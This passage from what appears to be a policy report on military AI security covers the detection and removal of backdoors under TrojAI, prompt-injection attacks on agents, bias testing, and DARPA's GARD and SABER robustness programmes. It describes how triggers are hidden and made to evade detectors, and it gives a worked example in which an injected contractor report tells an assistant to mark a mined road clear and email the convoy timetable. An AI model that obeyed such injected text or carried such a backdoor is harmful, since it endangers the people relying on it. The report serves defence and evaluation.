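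NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. The first main measure was cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability p of having a trojan, and its penalty is

−ln(p) if the model has a trojan, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

A detector that assigns 90% probability to its answer is penalised 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. One that always assigns 50% averages 0.69. Teams spent considerable effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, so the programme switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

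### Detecting a backdoor from the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's numbers without running the model:

1. Engineers collect models of the same kind that they know to be clean or trojaned.
2. For each layer, they calculate summary figures, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread.
3. They train a second, simpler model to separate clean from trojaned models using those figures.
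4. They apply it to the suspect model.

One team found that a trojaned image classifier can be detected from its last layer, which has a row of weights for each label. The model has to assign the attacker's chosen label to almost any picture that contains the trigger, so that label's row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. A simple statistical test for outliers can identify the row.

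The method is fast. One version checked all the models in a malware-detection round in about ten minutes and scored 0.99. But an attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them counters this, and it raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that read handwritten digits and had each started from different random weights. Sorting made the results worse on models that developers had adapted from a shared original, because a weight's position was a useful clue.

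### Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the suspect model and works backwards to the trigger. For the model that sorts soldiers from civilians, the steps are:

1. Take some ordinary pictures of soldiers and add the same small patch to each.
2. Calculate how each change to the patch would affect the model's score for "civilian".
3. Adjust the patch to raise that score, with a penalty for making the patch larger.
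4. Repeat until the patch stops improving, then do the same for other pairs of labels.

In symbols, the computer minimises

average of L(f(x with patch), target label) + c × size of patch

where c sets how heavily size counts. If a very small patch turns nearly every soldier into a civilian, the model probably has a backdoor.

The search takes a lot of computing time because a model with 100 labels has 9,900 ordered pairs of labels. In one object-detection round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, while existing scanners took about 50 hours. The Purdue University team met the limit by trying many possibilities briefly and continuing only with the promising ones.

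Finding a trigger in text takes another step, because a computer can't change a word slightly the way it can darken a pixel. The Purdue team gave every word in the vocabulary a probability of being part of the trigger, adjusted the probabilities, and checked whether the model reacted unusually strongly to the most likely words.

An attacker can also make the search for a trigger harder. Inversion works partly because a trojaned model's output stays steady when the trigger changes slightly, which helps the computer find the trigger. Researchers in the programme defeated detectors that rely on this kind of search by training the model to respond only to a more exact trigger.

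### How well the two methods worked

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in five rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
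| Language models, April 2024 | none listed | 1.00 |

Neither approach was consistently better, and the results depended heavily on the test. The 2022 object-detection round used two model designs and one dataset, which suited weight analysis. The 2023 round used more designs and datasets, and weight analysis did much worse.

Detectors also transferred poorly. Even among three early rounds that all used image classifiers, several detectors did well on the round they were built for and badly on the others. Moving from images to text took substantial extra work. Combining detectors from different teams helped. In one image round, a combination from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the best combination from a single team.

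False alarms would also be a problem for buyers. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but backdoors could be much rarer among downloaded models. If one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would flag about 100 clean models for every one with a backdoor. Engineers could use such a detector to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to reject models automatically.

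#### Why large models are harder

Weight analysis works less well on larger models because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many weights, changing each very little. Larger models also yield more summary figures, so engineers need more example models to learn which figures matter. Large models are expensive to make, however, and the first language-model round included only 12 examples, compared with 1,000 in the first image round.

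Trigger inversion is hard to apply to language models because the number of possible word sequences is enormous and the attacker isn't choosing from a short list of labels. The trigger could also be a topic, a date or the course of a conversation rather than a phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these features make the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

The winning method, BAIT, achieved the perfect score in the table despite this because it searched for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If a backdoor makes a model write a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word piece in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model keeps producing the same continuation. This works for a backdoor with a fixed output, but there is much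 less to detect if the backdoor makes a planning assistant give slightly worse advice in different words each time.

The hidden test set in that round also had only 12 models. If six had trojans and a detector caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

The Software Engineering Institute then tried the four best detectors from that round on models whose backdoor triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing, though in an earlier round on answering questions, detectors had scored almost as well on weaker backdoors. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an enemy. If a trigger has an independent 30% chance of hiding each vehicle, an enemy who sends ten vehicles has a 97% chance of hiding at least one.

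### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can learn a false shortcut from data that no one has tampered with. If most training pictures of cows show grass, the model may rely on the grass to identify cows. TrojAI's researchers call such weaknesses natural trojans, because an enemy who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger.

The testers trained a model to identify types of site in satellite pictures, then looked for conditions that changed its error rate. For military facilities, the error rate differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. It was also lower between longitudes 30 and 60 degrees east, which include most of the Middle East. These differences arose without any attack on the model. A military could run the same analysis on its own recognition models if it has records of when and where its pictures were taken.

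Natural weaknesses also cause false alarms. In most of the rounds the testers examined, at least half the teams' detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. These models had often received more adversarial training than other clean models, though not in every round. If the link is real, adversarial training, a standard defence against altered inputs, makes a clean model look more like a trojaned one.

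The testers also computed patches for clean models in one image round. Small patches could cause errors, but less reliably than planted triggers, which succeeded almost every time. This difference helps a detector tell the two apart. Who caused the weakness may not matter to the commander, since the remedy either way is to stop relying on the model in those conditions or to retrain it.

### Why removal remains unsolved

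Throwing away a trojaned model wastes an expensive product, so the programme also tested ways to repair one. Its measure, called fidelity, is

share of the attack's success removed × share of ordinary performance kept

If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

For image classifiers, pruning suspicious weights scored 0.52. A system that compared each input with known clean examples, and rejected those that appeared to contain a trigger, scored 0.79. Language models were harder to defend. In results from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after the repair. Another team reduced that to about 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, the same as guessing.

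These figures also depend on the testers having planted the triggers, which let them measure whether the triggers still worked. A military that repairs a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't calculate the fidelity of its repair. Reese and colleagues therefore warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend several layers of protection, including records of where data and models came from, filters on inputs, and continuous monitoring.

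### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection needs no access to the training data or the weights. Suppose a logistics assistant reads road reports from local contractors and can update the route map and send email. An enemy adds a sentence to one report telling the assistant to mark a mined road as clear and to email the convoy's timetable to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the attack has succeeded without any change to the model or its software.

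The attack is possible because a language model receives the officer's request and the contractor's report as one sequence of word pieces. In a conventional database, a programmer can send commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Developers train language models to give the user's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency and can fail.

The damage from prompt injection depends on what the AI assistant can do. The programmer Simon Willison, who named the attack in 2022, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An assistant that can only summarise reports could still mislead its reader, but it couldn't email private data to an attacker.

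The problem lasts longer when an AI agent stores information between tasks. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that plant false records in an agent's memory, where the records can affect later tasks. In another attack, invisible characters hide instructions in the configuration files that guide AI coding assistants. A programmer who reviews the file sees nothing wrong, and the assistant may then add insecure code to every program it helps write.

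#### How often the attacks succeed

Success rates depend heavily on the attacker's effort. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, but new attacks designed for that model worked 81%. A developer who had tested only the old attacks would have thought the agent fairly safe.

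Newer models resist attacks better, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that in one demanding test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases when the attacker had ten tries, and in 63% when the attacker had 100. If the attempts had been independent, with the same 4.7% chance each time, the figure for 100 tries would have been 99%, so some situations were much harder to attack than others. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so these figures shouldn't be used for current ones. A requirement should still state the number of attempts, because a system that meets "at most 5% of attacks succeed" could fail a third of the time against an enemy who sends ten malicious reports.

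Defenders have four main options:

- Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in documents.
- A filter can look for suspicious text before the model reads it.
- The system can ask a person to approve important actions.
- Ordinary software can restrict what the model may do, whatever it has read.

The first two lower the success rate but offer no guarantee. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Automation bias weakens human approval, especially if an officer sees hundreds of requests a day.

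Restrictions in ordinary software are more dependable because they don't rely on the model's judgement. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system with such restrictions. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second reads the untrusted documents but can't take actions. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a timetable to an address found in a contractor's report. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

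Like runtime assurance for aircraft, this works only for rules that simple software can check. The software can check who receives the timetable, but not whether a report of a clear road is true.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress addressed some of these risks in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains the act's main AI provisions. Section 1513 requires the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI with industry and universities. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering. It must match protection to the risk and build on existing standards, including NIST's security guidance and the Department's cybersecurity scheme for contractors.

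The Department must then apply the practices to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it, either by amending its contract rules or by similar action. In doing so, it must weigh the security benefits against the downside of slowing AI development. The act required a progress update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026.

Basumallik and colleagues expect the Department to favour speed in that balance. They cite its January 2026 strategy memorandum, which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum also gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

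Section 1533 required the Department to set up a team by 1 June 2026 to write a standard framework for assessing models, including their security. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the Department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The January strategy sets a 30-day pace for adopting new models, so the Department could adopt and replace several generations of a model before the first assessments are due.

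The act defines a system as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. A targeting assistant with 40 users could fall outside the mandatory assessment, even though an attacker might value it more than a popular tool for writing memos. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Department will assess such systems and consider requiring standards for them.

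The act also bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ban removes one possible source of tampering, but an American supplier may still train on poisoned web pages or adapt a model with a hidden backdoor. Until the new rules apply, a programme manager can write more specific requirements into a contract. The contract could require the supplier to list the sources of its data and the models it started from, sign every update, and give testers enough access to run both kinds of backdoor detector. For an assistant that reads outside documents, it could also specify which actions ordinary software must block and how many attacks testers will try.

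## Bias in data and outputs

The satellite-image model in the TrojAI tests had different error rates at different longitudes, even though nobody had tampered with it. Many people would call that bias, but official documents also use the word for other things. A requirement to "minimize bias" can't be tested unless it specifies which meaning applies.

For statisticians, bias is a number:

bias = average estimate − true value

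If software that counts people in drone video reports 80 on average when 100 are present, its bias is −20. If it undercounts by the same proportion everywhere, its owner can correct the counts by multiplying them by 1.25. The Defense Innovation Board also used the word neutrally in 2019, writing that "not all bias is bad". It wanted software that leans towards recognising enemy combatants and away from harming civilians.

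Bias can also mean that a system is wrong more often about some people or places than about others. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the word only when such a tendency is unintended, systemic and unfair. The Pentagon looked for this kind of bias in chatbots in 2024.

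In American policy, the newest meaning of "bias" is political slant, a language model's tendency to favour an ideology in its answers. The January 2026 strategy and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) both address bias in this sense, and the memorandum forbids national security agencies to develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias". A chatbot free of political slant could still give women worse medical advice than men.

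### How unequal errors get into military data

Some groups rarely appear in the data. SIPRI gives the example of a system that was trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs and so fails to detect them. The overall detection rate can be high despite such a failure. If 60 of the 3,000 people in a test set use wheelchairs and the software misses all 60 but nobody else, it still finds 98% of the people. Even if it finds all 60, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as about 5%.

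Tests can miss labelling errors when the test data contains the same errors. Suppose some civilian men in a district carry hunting rifles, and the people labelling the pictures mark every armed man as a fighter. A model that learns this rule will classify the hunters as fighters, and a test set labelled the same way will score each of these classifications as correct. Testers would need evidence from outside the pictures to find the mistake.

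The problem is worse when fighters wear no uniform, because developers must then choose indirect signs that someone is a combatant. SIPRI discusses prepaid phones and groups of young men carrying weapons, but in some communities civilians commonly use prepaid phones, and armed men may be hunting or celebrating. Developers may also choose poor signs of civilian presence or surrender. Software that estimates the number of civilians from phone activity will undercount people who have no phone, so a commander may expect a strike to harm fewer people than it does. A weapon that recognises surrender only by raised arms may attack someone who surrenders in another way.

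Data collected before a war become less representative as the war goes on, because the population changes. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict.

SIPRI developed these cases through interviews and a February 2025 workshop, where 15 experts from governments, industry, universities, civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross discussed hypothetical systems. The cases show plausible ways for bias to arise, but not how often it arises in fielded systems.

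No rule in the law of war mentions bias, but Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that it still matters legally, above all for the duty to take precautions in attack. Their post appeared on a Red Cross blog but gives their own views, not the Red Cross's. According to a report by their institute, SIPRI, a negligent failure to take reasonable precautions may violate the law even without proof of intent. A force that never compared its software's error rates between groups would therefore find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Lawyers still dispute whether the separate ban on "adverse distinction", which covers discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits, applies to attacks as well as to the treatment of prisoners.

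### One detector, two populations

Suppose a system watches 10,000 people in a valley and 10,000 in the hills above it. Each group includes 100 true targets, of whom the system finds 95. It wrongly flags 2% of the other people in the valley but 6% in the hills, where herders carry rifles.

| | Valley | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| True targets flagged | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Other people flagged | 198 of 9,900 | 594 of 9,900 |
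| Share of flagged people who are true targets | 95 / 293 ≈ 32% | 95 / 689 ≈ 14% |

A civilian in the hills is three times as likely to be flagged as one in the valley. An operator who has learned in the valley that about one flag in three is right will trust the system too much in the hills, which makes automation bias more dangerous there. The hills also produce more than twice as many flags. If each area has the same number of analysts, each flag in the hills will get less than half as much analyst time, although it needs more checking.

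A tester who pooled the two areas would report a false-alarm rate of 4%, which is wrong for both. A requirement should therefore limit the false-alarm rate in each area as well as the gap between the two rates. If it limited only the gap, a developer could comply by making the system worse in the valley.

Measuring a small gap in false-alarm rates between two areas also takes a lot of data. Suppose the limit on the gap is one percentage point and the true rate is 2% in both areas. With 1,000 independent pictures of civilians from each area, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.2 points at 95% confidence, so the test can't show that the system complies. With 3,000 from each, the margin falls to about 0.7 points.

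### Why bias can't be set to zero

Even if developers fixed the false alarms in the hills, the system would probably still treat the two populations unequally by some measure. Let p be the share of people who are true targets (the base rate), d the share of targets the system detects, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If d and f are the same in both areas but p is different, the share of flags that are correct must also differ. Suppose d is 95% and f is 2% in both areas, but most of the fighters leave the hills, so only 10 remain among 10,000 people. On average, the system will flag 9.5 of them and about 200 civilians. Only 4.5% of its flags in the hills will be correct, compared with 32% in the valley.

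The developers could make flags equally reliable in both areas by cutting the false-alarm rate in the hills to 0.2%, if they could do so without missing more targets. But a civilian in the valley would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as one in the hills. When base rates differ, a system that raises any false alarms cannot have the same detection rate, false-alarm rate and flag reliability in both areas.

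Someone has to decide which measure matters most. The false-alarm rate matters most to civilians under surveillance, while a commander looking at one flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. Soldiers nearby may care most about fighters the system misses. Using a stricter threshold for one group could reduce a harmful gap, but it means deliberately treating people differently because of their group, which again raises the unsettled question of adverse distinction.

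The base rate itself may be unreliable. If false alarms send more patrols into the hills, the patrols will find more of the fighters there than in the valley, and their records will make the hills look more dangerous than they are.

SIPRI also concludes that nobody can remove bias entirely, and recommends limits on use. Most of the experts it consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. SIPRI wants users of software that advises people to have time to check its output against other sources. Better local data would help too, but collecting them may mean more surveillance of the people the data are meant to protect.

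### What tests have found

The clearest measurements of unequal error rates come from face recognition, a civilian technology that armed forces can also use. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million pictures of more than 8 million people. When checking whether two pictures showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data were part of the cause. The algorithms are now old, so these figures don't describe current products. However, counting each kind of error separately for each group would also work for testing a military recognition system.

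The military has lacked the data for such a test. DARPA's *Bias Datasets for the Department of Defense (DoD)*, a call for proposals that closed in March 2025, acknowledged that no Department-specific datasets existed for evaluating a model's bias. DARPA asked bidders for datasets, a baseline model and measures, and suggested using generative AI to create synthetic military examples. Synthetic pictures could reveal a large gap, but their makers might leave out the same people who were missing from the original data.

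#### The bias bounties

The Pentagon's AI office began by paying the public to find biased answers from chatbots. Its first bias bounty ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 with a prize fund of $24,000, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran it, and the office chose another partner, BiasBounty.AI, for a second round, MeriTalk reported.

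The first-place winner explains the procedure in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. Participants typed prompts about imaginary but conceivable military uses into a chat window connected to an open-source language model. They pressed a button to report any answer that favoured or discriminated against a legally protected group. Most of the money went to the top three participants.

A bounty is a good way to find failures that testers hadn't thought of. It doesn't show how common they are, because participants look for bad answers and have no reason to report good ones. The number of reports also depends on the size of the prizes and the skill of the participants.

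#### The military-medicine trial

In autumn 2024 the office ran a larger exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 military clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers, that they invented realistic cases instead of using patients' records, and that the organisers concealed the models' identities.

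The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports more than 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities. A spokesperson confirmed that some involved demographic bias but gave few details.

The participants knew the work, so their findings are probably more relevant to military medicine than the general public's would be. But the Department did not release the total number of answers, so the rate of such findings is unknown. The 800 findings would be 10% of 8,000 answers but 1% of 80,000. The figure also combines bias with other weaknesses, and the Department did not say how the three models compared.

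A tester could measure possible bias with paired cases by writing 1,000 fictional patient notes, making two copies of each that differ only in the patient's sex, and asking the model whether the patient needs urgent care. Suppose it recommends urgent care for only the man in 60 pairs and for only the woman in 30. The gap is three percentage points, and if the model had no tendency either way, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 400. A doctor would still have to judge whether the difference was wrong, since sex can be medically relevant. The Department planned to turn the trial's findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future products, and pairs like these would suit that purpose.

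### From "equitable" to "objective"

These exercises grew out of a policy that treated unequal harm as the main problem. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board recommended that military AI be "equitable", meaning that the Department of Defense should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The Board avoided the word "fair" because the Department seeks an unfair advantage over the enemy in combat.

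The Board expected the "equitable" principle to matter more outside combat, for example in decisions about promotion. It cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho, whose automated formula for disability benefits used flawed data and produced disproportionate results for different populations. The Board also wanted service members to have a way to dispute a program's evaluation of them. The Department adopted "equitable" as one of five ethical principles in February 2020.

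Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a different view of bias in the Department of War's January 2026 strategy. He wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" had no place in the Department, so it must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". He gave the AI office 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity, which were to become a primary criterion for buying models. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy doesn't mention the ethical use of AI.

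In October 2026, GAO still described the Department's Responsible AI programme as the way it carries out the 2020 principles. Officials therefore work under both the older principle and the newer policy.

Hegseth's objection has a practical basis. An intelligence officer who asks a factual question needs the true answer, even if the model's developer would find it uncomfortable. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" also requires the language models that agencies buy to acknowledge uncertainty, as a careful analyst would, when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), repeats the order's requirement that these tools be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can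 readily see them.

Critics think these terms are too vague to enforce. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agrees that military AI needs accurate facts but asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations called the principles "ill-defined" and asked the government to remove them from draft terms for civilian contracts. The Defense Innovation Board had already written in 2019 that every AI system reflects choices about data and measures, so emphasising complete objectivity is misleading.

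#### What a tester could measure

So far the Pentagon relies heavily on paperwork. On 20 October 2026 its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent buyers templates for requesting and enforcing compliance, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Vendors must supply enough information for the Pentagon to judge whether a model follows the order, though those further from the original developer may have less to provide. The budget office's rules require a summary of the training process and the model's benchmark scores, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Such documents can show what a developer intended, but testers have to examine the model's answers to learn how it behaves.

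| Aim | Possible measurement | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable treatment | Misses and false alarms for each group; answers to paired cases that differ only in the person's group | Which measure to equalise when base rates differ |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on questions with known answers; whether confidence falls when the evidence conflicts | Questions with no known answer, such as an enemy's plans |
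| Political neutrality | Change in refusals, tone or conclusions when the tester swaps the parties in a request | Whether the two parties' cases really deserve the same answer |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that is wrong about both parties equally often is neutral but not truthful.

The aims of equity and accuracy can also be compatible. Suppose a medical chatbot is tested on fictional patients and misses 10% of heart attacks in men and 20% in women. If the developer retrains it on more women's cases and the rate for women falls to 10% with no increase in false alarms, the chatbot has become more equitable and more accurate. If the developer instead makes it treat almost every symptom in women as an emergency, it will miss fewer heart attacks but send many healthy women to hospital, and a buyer could reasonably object that the tuning distorts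 its answers. To tell the two cases apart, the buyer needs the rates of missed heart attacks and false alarms for each sex.

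## How research funders specify and test resistance to attack

Resistance to attack is harder to specify in a contract than the accuracy of a medical chatbot. A buyer can count the heart attacks the chatbot misses because doctors know which patients had one, but an enemy chooses the conditions of an attack and will change them once a defence appears. Military research agencies therefore often fund a defence and the means of testing it at the same time.

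DARPA starts with a broad agency announcement, a public call for proposals from companies and universities. In it, the agency divides the work into technical areas, sets out what the attacker may know and do, defines a measure, sets a target for each phase, and says who will do the testing. These targets are much closer to testable requirements than the Department's 2018 aims were. But they apply to research, so a team that misses one may lose its funding without delaying any weapon.

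DARPA applied this outline very differently in its two main programmes on attacks. It paid researchers to build defences in GARD, announced in 2019, and pays them to carry out attacks in SABER, announced in 2025.

### What DARPA asked for in GARD

DARPA complained in 2019 that each defence worked only against particular attacks, so attackers soon found a way round it. In its call for a four-year programme, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the agency refused to fund work aimed at a single attack. It wanted a theory of why models can be fooled, defences against broad classes of attack, and tests in realistic scenarios.

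Several teams would work on theory and defences, and one would build the test platform. No company could do both. DARPA separately chose a government evaluator to design the scenarios and run the tests.

The agency also defined how much an attacker might know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A blind attacker can't query the model at all, and has to compute an attack on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Attackers could alter a digital picture, put a sticker on a real street sign, or poison the training data. Every team had to defend still pictures and either sound or video.

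DARPA's measures compare a model's accuracy in four situations:

- N is its accuracy with no attack and no special defence.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The main measures are

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

Recovery, which DARPA calls the Defense Figure of Merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. Improvement is the accuracy the new defence restores divided by the accuracy the existing one restores. Suppose an attack cuts a recogniser's accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 25%, and a new one brings it back to 50%. Recovery is 40/80, or 0.5, and improvement is 40/15, or about 2.7.

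| Phase | Sensors | What attackers gain | Recovery target | Improvement target, pictures | Improvement target, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | One | Published attacks on inputs or training data | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | Several of one kind | Black-box access, combined attacks, backdoors | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 (18 months) | Different kinds together | White-box access, more resources | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

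The defence in the example would pass Phase 1. In Phase 2 it would meet the improvement target for pictures but miss the recovery target.

#### Targets that could not always be reached

DARPA suggested the adversarial training that Madry and colleagues had tested in 2017 as an existing defence to compare against. In that test it raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 46%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network with no attack. Its recovery was therefore

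(46 − 3.5) / (95 − 3.5) ≈ 0.46

This is already well above the Phase 1 target. But to achieve an improvement of 3, a new defence would need an accuracy under attack of 3.5 + 3 × 42.5, or 131%.

In general, a team could reach an improvement of 3 only if the existing defence restored about a third of the lost accuracy or less. For sound and video, the existing defence would have had to restore about 1% of it or less. The targets may still have been possible in some scenarios, because DARPA planned to use much larger picture collections and attacks on sound and video had received little study. A funder can avoid setting unreachable targets by trying its formula on published results before putting it in a contract.

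Because scores vary with the sample of inputs, DARPA required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results, but this wording is also ambiguous. A strict evaluator could take it to mean that nine samples in ten must reach the target, while a team with a poor defence could argue that only its best sample in ten must.

### What happened when attackers adapted

A recovery score can be misleadingly high if the test uses a weak attack. Suppose the same recogniser gets a defence that slightly scrambles each picture before it reaches the model. An attack computed for the undefended model mostly fails, accuracy under attack rises to 82%, and recovery is 0.9. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can look for a pattern that works on average over many scrambled copies. If this attack cuts accuracy to 14%, recovery falls to 0.05. Researchers call it an adaptive attack because the attacker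 designs it for a particular defence.

DARPA limited GARD's tests to published attacks, including any that appeared during the programme, and barred the research teams from inventing new ones. The platform team could adjust a published attack to suit a scenario, for instance by making it work on a printed object, and white-box attackers would know how the defence worked. Breaking a new kind of defence often takes a new kind of attack, so the ban on new attacks could make an unusual defence look stronger than it was.

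Research outside the programme's formal evaluations showed how large the difference can be. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry examined 13 defences published at leading conferences. The defences' developers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves, but Tramèr and colleagues got round all 13 by designing a separate attack for each. Researchers had similar results in 2025 with defences against prompt injection.

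DARPA has not published a table of its own evaluators' scores, so outsiders cannot tell which GARD teams met which targets, but results from the wider field give some idea. By 2024, when the programme was winding down, the best published defence on the small pictures from the 2017 test kept about 74% accuracy under a strong standard attack. Using the undefended figures from 2017, that is a recovery of about 0.77, much better than 0.46 but well short of 0.95. This result covers only faint changes to the pixels, not printed patches or tarpaulins.

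GARD therefore ended without the promised general defence. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran it, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses". That may well be true, but the best available defence can still fail against most of the attacks an enemy could try. Adversarial robustness remains one of three research aims of AI Forge, which involves DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre (DARPA, 2026).

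### What GARD left behind

The programme's lasting products are tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, lists four that anyone can use:

- Armory is a platform on which researchers can repeat a test exactly. A user writes a file that specifies the model, data, attack, defence and measures, and Armory runs the combination and reports the scores.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences. IBM started it before GARD, and Armory can draw on it.
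- APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, with natural variation in distance, angle and light.
- A set of "test dummies" from Google contains defences built on common ideas, so that evaluators can practise breaking them.

Armory addresses the common problem of two teams reporting different scores for the same defence because they set up the attack differently. The practice defences are for evaluators who have never broken a defence and may mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. Neither tool replaces a skilled attacker, because the library contains only published attacks, and a recogniser that survives all of them may still fail against a new one.

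Turek said that DARPA had given some of the tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's AI office, which could adapt them for military use. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek didn't name a weapon or software programme that had to run the tools, or a fielded model that had changed because of them.

DARPA excluded military systems and data from GARD because the programme was basic research. Its scores therefore could not show how a real vehicle with several sensors would behave when an enemy was trying to deceive it.

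### SABER's attacks on real vehicles

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that a test in ordinary conditions gives no evidence about behaviour under attack. The white paper proposes search-based testing, in which a program automatically varies simulated conditions to find those that make a system fail. This method requires few resources, but the white paper still lists jamming and spoofing, which a military certifier would care about, as "next steps".

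SABER attacks vehicles outdoors, which is a more expensive approach. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated the known attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems are "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that laboratory researchers usually have complete control of the data and full access to the model.

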